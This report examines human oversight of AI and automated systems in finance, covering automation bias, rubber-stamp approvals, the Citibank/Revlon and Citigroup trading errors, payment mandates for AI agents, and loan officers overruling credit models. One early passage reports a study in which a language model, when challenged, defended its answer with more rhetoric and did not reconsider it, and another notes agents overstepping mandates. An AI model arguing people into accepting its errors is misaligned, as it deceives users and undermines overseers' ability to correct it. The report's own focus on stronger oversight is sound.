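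Language models also make errors harder to spot. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, and a sentence that misstates a borrower's turnover reads as smoothly as a correct one. Asking the model to defend its answer may not help. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 management consultants in which the model, when challenged, produced more arguments for its analysis instead of reconsidering it. Stephen Downes objects that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Newer models may behave differently, but the borrower's accounts are better evidence than the model's arguments for its own answer.

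People also lose skills when software does the work for them. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024) describes an accounting firm that relied on software to keep track of fixed assets such as buildings and machines. When the firm lost the software, its accountants struggled to do the work by hand, which disrupted their clients' business. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) found that workers and managers can both fail to notice such a loss. People who can no longer prepare an asset register also can't easily judge whether the software has prepared it correctly, though nobody may notice this while the software works.

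### Whether oversight harms the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that someone must supervise an agent while it works, not just review the final output, because agents can take costly or irreversible steps and no test can cover every sequence of steps in advance. But an agent produces plans, messages and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. The supervisor starts to approve steps out of habit and, by leaving the work to the agent, gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

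The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour such output and make the next version harder to supervise.

The paper disputes the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents take actions, whereas search engines return results for a person to judge, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. It agrees that better explanations and logs are necessary but challenges the view that they will solve the problem, since explanations can increase unjustified trust.

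The position paper reports no new experiments, and the strength of the evidence varies across the steps of its argument. Many experiments document automation bias. The evidence on lost skill is thinner, and part of it comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from a study of essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to do their own work, so it gives only indirect support to the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." The argument applies better to someone who only reads summaries and clicks "approve" than to an analyst who spends the day recalculating ratios from original accounts, because the analyst is practising the skill that the job requires.

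*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied oversight as a job. In four workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses, concentrated on borderline cases, or picked tests that were easy and pleasant to grade.

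Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. The researchers combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight software. The study was small and measured how people experienced the work, not what share of errors they caught, and the two can conflict. A credit analyst who reviews the files that are pleasant to read will enjoy the day more but may find fewer errors. Looking for known weaknesses and borderline cases is more promising because it should both improve the experience and catch a larger share of errors.

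### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct way to check a model's result is to recalculate it independently and compare the answers. This works best when the second calculation is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), AI reviewers looked for planted errors in code and documents. Pairs of reviews of different kinds found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for pairs of the same kind. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and even the better pairs missed more than four in ten errors.

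Adding a second reviewer can increase the number of errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, with unrelated mistakes. If either reviewer can override the software, they miss only 32 errors but spoil 195 correct outputs, which leaves 227 errors, more than with no review. If both must agree to an override, they miss 128 errors but spoil only one correct output, which leaves 129. The second reviewer then needs to check only the 218 outputs that the first wants to change.

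Analysts can check a model's output more quickly when it shows its sources. If a memo links each figure to the right line of the accounts, an analyst can verify a number in seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. There is less evidence that explaining how the model reached its answer helps. When Amarasinghe and colleagues showed their fraud analysts which factors had driven the score, the analysts slowed from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67 and made no better decisions, though they felt more confident. Deliberately irrelevant explanations worked about as well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident,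 but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

A firm can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduced over-reliance in experiments. It does not prevent over-reliance entirely, since the medical experts made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct ones. The method also takes time, because forming a judgement is often most of the work. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. The method suits a few large loans better than thousands of invoices.

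A firm can measure whether checking works by planting errors for reviewers to find. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes, careful review and rubber-stamping can look the same in a record that shows only approvals and rejections. If a supervisor plants 90 wrong memos in the queue over several months, the share that reviewers catch gives their catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The supervisor must include hard errors as well as typing mistakes, and must remove any memos the reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Re-examining the reviewers' overrides gives the false override rate. There is a strong case for using planted errors as a measurement, but less evidence that they keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, and warn that firms could use the data to monitor employees.

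### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a credit memo. Software drafts it in seconds, the analyst spends 45 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in four is so poor that the analyst has to start again. The average time is 45 minutes plus a quarter of 60, which is 60 minutes, so the software has saved nothing. In general, it saves time only if

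*V* / *H* < 1 − *r*

where *V* is the checking time, *H* the time to do the work by hand and *r* the share of outputs that someone must redo.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, provides realistic values. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. According to Lijo, if an expert reviews everything, GPT-5, a model from 2025, can speed up the work by a factor of at most 3.6, however good its output is. Once experts had also redone the failed tasks, the factor was only 1.12 to 1.39. Newer models fail less often, which brings the speedup closer to the limit, but only faster checking can raise the limit.

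Checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task when the reviewer has to repeat it. An analyst must read everything the software read to find out whether a memo has left out a debt. A surveyor testing a valuation more or less has to make another one. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that AI agents complete audit documents much faster than auditors, but not well enough to use without professional review, so the agents' value depends partly on how easily auditors can check their work.

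When errors are rare enough, checking costs more than it saves. Lijo derives a threshold for this from the average time it takes to find an error (*κ*), the time to repair it (*R*) and the cost of missing it (*c*), all in minutes. Checking pays only if the software's error rate is above

*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%. The formula assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct outputs, so the true threshold is higher. Before a bank stops checking, it also has to show that its software is this accurate, which in this example takes 352 memos in a row without an error.

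## Approving a transaction before it happens

A reviewer can correct a wrong figure in a credit memo the next day, but by then a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort the actions of AI agents into twelve classes, mainly by how hard each is to undo. They rate drafting a document as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. They argue that, judged on actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

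An approval serves three purposes. When the manufacturer's manager releases Friday's batch of supplier payments, the release authorises the bank to move the money. It is also the last chance to compare the payments with the invoices, and it records who agreed to what, and when. A manager who approves the batch without checking it still authorises the payments and leaves a record.

### Maker and checker

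Many firms have one person, the maker, prepare a payment and another, the checker, approve it. A sound procedure for the manufacturer's £4,800 invoice would run as follows.

1. The maker enters the supplier, the account number and the amount. The system does not let the maker release the payment.
2. The system freezes these details and puts the payment in the checker's queue.
3. The checker opens the original invoice and the supplier's record and compares them with the frozen payment.
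4. The checker approves the payment or returns it with a reason. If anyone changes a detail afterwards, the approval lapses.
5. The software sends exactly the payment that the checker approved and logs both names, the times and the details.

The maker can also be software. If an AI agent prepares the payment, the checker may be the only person who looks at it.

Against theft, the procedure works because a dishonest maker needs an accomplice. Against honest mistakes, it works only if the checker would not make the same mistake. Suppose a share *s* of the maker's errors come from a false belief that the whole team holds, and each of *n* reviewers independently catches a share *c* of the others. The share of errors that gets through is

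*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ

Suppose every reviewer misses errors that come from a false belief they all share, and each independently catches 60% of the rest. If no errors come from a shared belief, three reviewers let through about 6% of errors. If a fifth do, one reviewer lets through 52%, two let through 33% and three let through 25%. Adding more reviewers can't reduce this below 20%.

The checker also has to see what the software will execute. A maker who means to pay £4,800 but types £48,000 will tell the checker that the payment is for £4,800. If the checker reads only that message, the checker will miss the error.

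### Citibank and Revlon, 11 August 2020

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan from a group of lenders to Revlon, the cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020, Citibank had to pass on some interest to the lenders. The outstanding principal, about $894 million, was not due for another three years. *In Re* (2022), an opinion of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, explains how Citibank paid the principal as well.

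In the bank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to make the interest payment was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. By default, the software would wire out the principal along with the interest. Under the bank's manual, staff had to set the front, fund and principal fields to the wash account to keep the principal in the bank, but the maker set only the principal field.

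Citibank required three people to handle such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the principal field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The maker emailed the checker that the principal was going there, and the checker reviewed the transaction and passed the same message to the approver.

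The maker's task took half an hour, and the software then wired out the full principal from Citibank's own funds. The bank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back, but lenders who had received about $500 million refused. The mistake had repaid them in full at a time when Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent and its loans were trading at 20% to 30% of face value. A trial court let them keep the money. In September 2022 the Second Circuit set that judgment aside because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, more than two years after the transfers, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

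Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest, so the outgoing wires exceeded the incoming funds by almost $900 million. An automatic check that compared the two totals and blocked any excess would have stopped the payment, even though nobody involved understood the three fields. Adding a fourth reviewer would not have helped if that person held the same belief about the principal field.

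### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

Less than two years later, a London trader in the same banking group approved a far larger mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

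The trader did check the size. The field they looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, adds that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader could override all of them with one click. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but because price data was missing, its message said only that the total could not be found. A final confirmation screen did show the value of the remaining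 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order-entry system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after entering it. The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by then, but a broad index of European shares had already briefly fallen more than 4% below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

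The monitoring staff didn't catch the mistake either. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed that work to another team because of staff leave. That team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. When the market fell, its members phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause.

With a soft block, traders can approve their own mistakes. A hard block stops the order until the trader changes it or somebody else changes the limit. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. According to the FCA, such a block would have cancelled the entire basket.

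Eleven days after the error, the London desk introduced a hard block at $4 billion. That limit is 69 times the size of the intended trade, so an order 50 times too large could still get through with only soft warnings, as before. A lower limit would stop more legitimate orders while prices move. A firm could instead send baskets of, say, $100 million to $4 billion to a second trader, who did not type the order and has no reason to expect a particular number.

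### When customers approve a fraud

A deceived customer means to make the payment they approve, but for a false reason. For example, a caller who claims to work for a bank's fraud department might persuade a customer to move £9,000 to a "safe account". British and European rules on strong customer authentication require at least two independent proofs of identity, based on something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The customer willingly provides them. These proofs show the bank that the right person approved the payment, but not whether that person knows who will receive the money.

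An extra confirmation screen may not help, because the caller is still on the line and can explain it away. In effect, the fraudster is the maker and the customer is a checker who has only the maker's version of the facts. The manufacturer's clerk avoids this problem by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, and so gets information the fraudster does not control.

In Britain, the sending bank must reimburse a defrauded customer in most cases, even if the customer approved the payment, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). In this example, each bank would pay £4,500. The sending bank therefore has a reason to check unusual payments even after the customer approves them, and the receiving bank has a reason to check the accounts it opens. Both also have a reason to delay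 more payments, including honest ones, so the rule doesn't remove the trade-off between missed frauds and false alarms.

### Agents that pay

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight to London for less than £300. The traveller can approve each purchase, sign a mandate with limits or put money in a wallet for the agent to spend.

| Arrangement | What the traveller approves | What the agent can spend | What can still go wrong |
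|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | One particular flight, just before payment | The price on the screen | The traveller clicks without reading the details |
| Signed mandate | Any single flight to London on certain dates for up to £300 | £300 | The flight meets the terms but does not suit the traveller |
| Pre-funded wallet | A deposit of £300 | £300 | The agent buys something else entirely |

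Approving each purchase gives the traveller the most control, but a cheap fare found overnight may be gone by morning. With a mandate, the traveller decides earlier and in general terms, so the wording matters more. A mandate for repeated purchases also needs a limit on the total, as supplier payments do. A wallet limits the total automatically but does not restrict what the agent buys, so it works best with a mandate.

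Payment rules are designed for a person who is present. An agent has no fingerprint and can't respond to a phone notification as its user would. Freshfields describes a workaround in which the customer authenticates once and the agent receives a token that is valid only for a limited time and purpose. No current British or European rule explicitly provides for authentication that a non-human initiates, so firms may need guidance from regulators. Fraud models can also flag agents' payments as theft, because agents may make many payments within seconds. To tell an agent from a thief, a bank needs to know what the customer told the agent to do.

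Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, provides a tamper-resistant record of that instruction through a chain of digital credentials. A provider issues a credential to the user, who attaches limits, such as a maximum amount, before delegating the purchase to the agent. The evidence travels with the payment, so others can check whether the agent stayed within the limits. If somebody changed £300 to £3,000 afterwards, the signature would no longer match. Each participant can see the parts it needs, but none sees the full record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*. Mastercard's specification, *Verifiable Intent*, is still a draft, at version 0.1.

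Google's Agent Payments Protocol covers how agents receive authority and carry out transactions. Its Universal Commerce Protocol, launched in January 2026 according to PPC Land, lets agents buy from different retail platforms without a custom connection to each one. Google has since donated the payments protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

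Such a record can show that an agent exceeded its mandate, but not that the user understood the mandate or that the agent chose well. Suppose the traveller needs to land at Heathrow and the agent books a flight to Luton. The record proves a breach if the mandate specified Heathrow, but if it specified only London, the record proves that the agent complied, and the traveller has weak grounds for complaint about a ticket they can't use.

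At the Singapore FinTech Festival in November 2026, a moderator asked Richard Wormald, Mastercard's president for Asia-Pacific, who should pay when an agent books the wrong airport. Wormald replied that the merchant that fulfils an online order is generally liable, and that agents may eventually have to bear some of the liability, according to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*. Freshfields suggests that regulators might respond to fraudulent payments made through agents by copying the British reimbursement rules, which would put much of the cost on banks. Whether the traveller has a binding contract with the airline is a separate question of contract law.

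The Business Times reports that major American banks have already blocked or restricted outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts, and that some are changing their user agreements to hold customers responsible for what their agents do. Leong Yung Chee, chief financial officer of the Singaporean bank UOB, called such access inevitable "within bounds" but said that neither users nor the rules protecting them were ready. UOB already runs about 30 agents internally, for work such as fraud detection and customer screening. Leong accepted that if a bank's own AI tool gives advice that leads to a bad transaction, the customer will sue the bank, not the software company.

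Making customers liable for losses caused by outside agents gives them a reason to write narrow mandates. But it also gives an agent's developer less reason to repair faults and track how often the agent fails for other people, which customers can't do themselves.

### Testing whether approval is real

A log of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone read the payments, so a bank needs other evidence that its approvers are checking them. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard way to collect it, in which financial firms would publish or hold a profile of each AI agent, stating what the agent may do, in what setting, under what controls and with how much autonomy. Their paper is a draft for comment from a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks.

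The scale of autonomy runs from T0, where the software can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within limits without approval. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees which account or record it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and requests human help in uncertain cases. An agent counts as T3 if the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, even if its software has an approval button. Such an agent would breach the policy of a bank that allows agents to prepare payments only with human approval.

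The evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows the consequences of an action. The paper also calls for samples of past reviews and tests with deliberately wrong proposals. Even an independent assessor would need the firm's approval logs, because a laboratory test can't show how staff behave in their normal work.

The time a reviewer takes can reveal the most obvious failures. In London, the pop-up appeared at 8:56 and the algorithm began creating orders at 8:56:40. To read all 711 warnings in 40 seconds, the trader would have had to read almost 18 a second. But timing would have revealed little at Citibank, where three people looked at the payment and misunderstood what they saw. A reviewer can also open a payment, do something else and approve it ten minutes later without having checked it.

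A reviewer's rejection rate is meaningful only when compared with the agent's error rate. If 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row without finding an error, so such a run is suspicious. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 74% and the same run proves little. Reviewers who know that managers watch the rejection rate can also reject a few harmless payments to look careful.

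Tests with planted errors are harder for reviewers to fake, and a firm can also use them to measure its reviewers' catch rate. A few planted errors are enough to expose someone who never reads, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time. But at Citibank, such a test would have revealed the problem only if its designer had known that all three fields mattered and had planted a payment with one of them set.

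Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds that would separate real approval from reflex. They also leave open whether tests of complacency predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations, and they want safeguards against using the results to punish staff. A bank whose reviewers keep failing can redesign the review, or accept that the agent is acting alone and strengthen the automatic limits. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested way to stop safely may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person.

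## What loan officers add or lose when they overrule a credit model

Even an attentive person can make a decision worse by overruling software that was right. Lending is a good field for studying how often this happens, because lenders record whether borrowers repay, and some have used random assignment to compare people with software. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments compared different things.

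### What an officer may know

Economists distinguish hard information, such as a year of bank transactions, from soft information, which only the person who collected it can easily verify. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, lends to very small firms that have no audited accounts. According to *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015), one of its loan officers may estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. That count is soft information because nobody at head office can check it.

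An officer may also know about something that happened after the model's data ended, such as the loss of a big customer, or may have read a document that the model never received. The bakery's fire could be an example of the latter, since the accounts show one bad year but only a letter from the insurer explains it.

Whether such a fact should change the decision depends on the model's estimate. Suppose the model, without knowing about the fire, puts the bakery's risk of default at 9%, just above the bank's 8% cut-off. Suppose also that a one-off accident explains the bad year for 30% of similar firms that go on to repay and for 10% of those that default. Taking the fire into account then cuts the odds of default to a third of what they were, from 9 to 91 to 3 to 91. The risk is now about 3.2%, and the officer is right to lend. If the model's estimate had been 25%, the same fire would bring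 the risk down only to 10%, which is still above the cut-off, and the officer should refuse.

This reasoning fails if the model's estimate already accounts for the fire, for example because the accounts listed the damage as an exceptional cost. In that case, the true risk is still 9%. An officer who counts the fire a second time will believe the risk is 3.2% and make a loan the bank should have refused. To use soft information well, officers need to know what information the model already includes.

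### What can distort the officer's judgement

Pay is one source of distortion, because an officer who earns a bonus for each loan has a reason to find soft information that favours approval. Taking away the officer's right to overrule the model doesn't remove that reason. Paravisini and Schoar cite research by Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) on lending that relied solely on a credit score. Officers who were paid per loan still used discretion by distorting the information they entered into the computer, which was harder to see than overruling the model.

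Prejudice can lead an officer to demand more from some applicants than from others. A tired officer may also rely on only two or three striking facts in a file that contains thirty.

Officers may also distrust the model, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. Even an accurate credit model gives low risk estimates to some borrowers who later default, and an officer who remembers them may conclude that the model doesn't work.

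*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) mentions a study by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, in which most managers did not change their beliefs when they saw an algorithm's findings. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) cites research from outside lending in which senior workers often gained less from AI than junior ones, possibly because they trusted it less. If the same is true in banks, the people with the most authority to overrule a model may learn the least from it.

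### Why refusals are hard to score

A bank doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid (the selection problem). If it judges officers only by the loans they made, it will see their bad approvals but not their bad refusals, so overcautious officers will look better than they are.

Harding and Vasconcelos studied 37,449 credit ratings that a large American bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each customer's risk on a scale up to 15, the riskiest, and a manager could then change the rating. Managers often did, usually to a higher-risk one. The bank judged them by how much risk they took on, which gave them a reason to be cautious. The data include only 359 defaults, and the researchers did not try to test whether the changes were right.

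The researchers found that machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy from information in the bank's own systems, including notes on the quality of a firm's management. If that figure is representative, software could have learned much of what the managers added. But the figure may overstate the models' accuracy, because the average customer appears in the data more than eight times.

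Randomly assigning applicants to loan officers helps show whether refusals were justified. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to a strict officer and another 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict officer approves 500, and 40 default. The lenient officer approves 600, and 70 default. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, the lenient officer's 100 extra loans led to about 30 extra defaults. That 30% default rate suggests the strict officer was right to refuse such applicants. If there had been only five extra defaults, the refusals would have lost the lender good business. This method assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, which is false if they disagree about what makes a good borrower.

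*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) tests for bias at a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. If examiners hold all groups to the same standard, borrowers who barely qualify should be about equally profitable in each group. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, the firm's preferred measure, but showed no significant bias on the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate them. They may have been doing what the firm rewarded. If so, changing the performance measure would help more than bias training.

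A lender can also find out whether its officers' refusals were right by granting a random sample of the loans they refused. In the earlier example of a cut-off, a borrower with a 20% risk cost the lender $200 on average, so 100 such loans would lose about $20,000.

### Giving a credit committee a score

Paravisini and Schoar tested whether a score helps people who already have soft information. Their four-month experiment began in November 2010 in eight of BancaMia's urban branches, where committees of loan officers, credit specialists and the branch manager decided on loans. When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant randomly assigned the application to one of three procedures. Committees discussed 335 applications without a score and 563 with one. For the other 523, they recorded a provisional decision and then saw the score.

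A statistical model calculated the score from information the loan officer had collected, including impressions such as how well organised the business seemed, so the score contained no new facts.

Without a score, the committees did not decide 11% of applications. They either sent these to a regional manager, whose basic pay was four to eight times a loan officer's, or sent the officer back for more information. Scores reduced undecided cases by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. With scores, the committees also spent 16% longer on each application, or roughly 45 seconds.

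When committees made provisional decisions before seeing the score, about three quarters of the increase in decisions came at that stage, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards. The score therefore affected decisions mostly because committees expected to see it. The researchers could not establish why this expectation mattered. Members may have worried about looking like poor judges of credit, or may have felt safer making a difficult decision knowing the score would be there to justify it.

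The evidence that the loans improved is weaker. Default rates did not differ significantly between applications with and without a score, but committees seem to have learned to guess the scores within about two months, which makes that comparison less informative. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar branches outside the experiment and found that defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the eight. For scale, 9.5% of loans approved without a score defaulted. The 1.2-point difference is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

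Loan officers had already screened the applicants, so the committees rejected hardly anyone and mostly decided how much to lend. No branch lent on the score alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a score can lead people to work harder and make more decisions, but it cannot show whether people improved on the score.

### Letting lenders adjust the model's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta came closer to testing that in *Machine + Man* (2019). They studied 428 trade creditors (companies that let their business customers pay later) that used a credit information platform called Credit2B. The platform's neural network predicted which customers would pay late and recommended a credit limit for each. In December 2018 a random half of the companies received a slider that let them raise or lower this limit, and were told to use their expertise and private information.

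The other companies could still depart from the recommendation, but less easily, because many of them needed the platform's report to approve a loan. The experiment therefore compares companies that had more discretion with those that had less, not human decisions with automated ones.

Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the companies with the slider. They lowered many limits slightly and raised a smaller number by a lot, without lending more in total. They seem to have used their knowledge mainly to identify customers the model had underrated.

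Almost all the benefit came from private firms without social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, extra discretion made no detectable difference. This suggests that people added information mainly where the model had very little.

Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. That may have been deliberate, because orders grew far more at companies with the slider than at the others. A sales-minded creditor may accept some late payment in return for more business, while a model trained only to predict late payment does not account for sales. But the order figures covered each creditor as a whole, so the researchers could not tell whether the extra orders came from the customers who paid late.

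These findings call for some caution because two months is a short time to judge credit, the researchers did not register their choice of subgroups in advance, and Costello served on the platform's advisory board. But in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern at a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. The soft information in their written comments included family support for the borrower and explanations of lawsuits.

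An article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014) also argued that loan officers added value despite their biases, even alongside a model with more than 700 pieces of data about each borrower. Models have improved since then, so this result is a weak guide to current lending.

How a lender asks its officers to treat the model may also matter. Tian Lu of Arizona State University tested this in a field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This fits the earlier finding that people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. An officer who questions a recommendation may still find that it was right, so the result doesn't imply that officers should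 overrule the model more often.

### Replacing the officer altogether

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that software did clearly better than people. Starting in 2013, a large American car lender randomly assigned each loan application either to an automated system or to one of its human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. Slides the researchers presented in 2021 describe about 2 million applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans.

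The underwriters' loans earned a return of 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% increase, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a 6.8% reduction. The software also charged about 0.44 points more interest, so part of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more.

People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complicated ones. This doesn't fit the common view that software should handle easy cases and leave the difficult ones to officers. It is compatible with the slider experiment, in which people helped most with obscure firms, because a complicated file can still contain plenty of information. A car buyer with a low credit score, heavy debts and a past bankruptcy has a complicated file, but it contains all the facts, and software is good at weighing many facts together. If a small supplier's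 customer has no public information, the model has almost nothing to work with, but the customer may be quite simple to assess for somebody who has visited its premises.

Incentives also seem to have hurt the underwriters' results. To limit risk, the lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value. Because the lender had to bid against others for each loan, underwriters had a reason to offer risky borrowers attractive terms just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' loans there went to riskier people at lower interest rates. After three years, the software's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

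The experiment shows that a lender can't assume its staff would improve on a model just because they are experienced. It did not test overrides, because the underwriters and the software worked separately. Underwriters who had seen the software's assessment might have done better.

### Racial gaps

Profit is only one measure of a loan officer's decisions. In the United States, researchers have also asked whether officers' discretion widens racial gaps in access to credit.

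The Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, was an unusual test because private lenders decided which firms to serve but the federal government guaranteed the loans. Fear of default could therefore hardly justify a refusal. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported that these firms were least likely to get the loans from small and medium-sized banks, where staff had the most room for personal judgement.

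When traditional banks automated their procedures, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Differences in application method, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud could not fully explain the gaps in lending. But automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve a wider area, so prejudice accounts for only part of the change. Automation was also not randomly assigned to banks.

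American mortgage lenders run applications through automated underwriting systems that are not given the applicant's race, and may then apply their own judgement. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared the systems' recommendations with lenders' decisions. Lenders often applied tougher standards than the systems did (Bhutta and colleagues, 2021 version), so they refused some people the software would have approved.

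Most of the racial gap in refusals disappeared once the researchers accounted for risk factors such as credit scores and debt, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. They then used the automated systems' recommendations to investigate the remaining gap. The systems are not given applicants' race, so if their recommendations still differ by race among applicants who look alike in the researchers' data, they are probably using risk factors that the researchers could not observe. Such factors explained at least part of the remaining gap, which suggests that biased overrides accounted for fewer refusals than earlier research had indicated.

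According to the ABA Banking Journal, the researchers acknowledge that their data may leave out people whom lenders discouraged from applying. They also point out that the United States created its mortgage reports to fight discrimination, and warn that prejudice could return if enforcement weakened. The role of enforcement may help to reconcile the two studies. Mortgage officers apply standard criteria under a regulator's supervision, whereas banks made pandemic loans in a hurry and at almost no risk to themselves.

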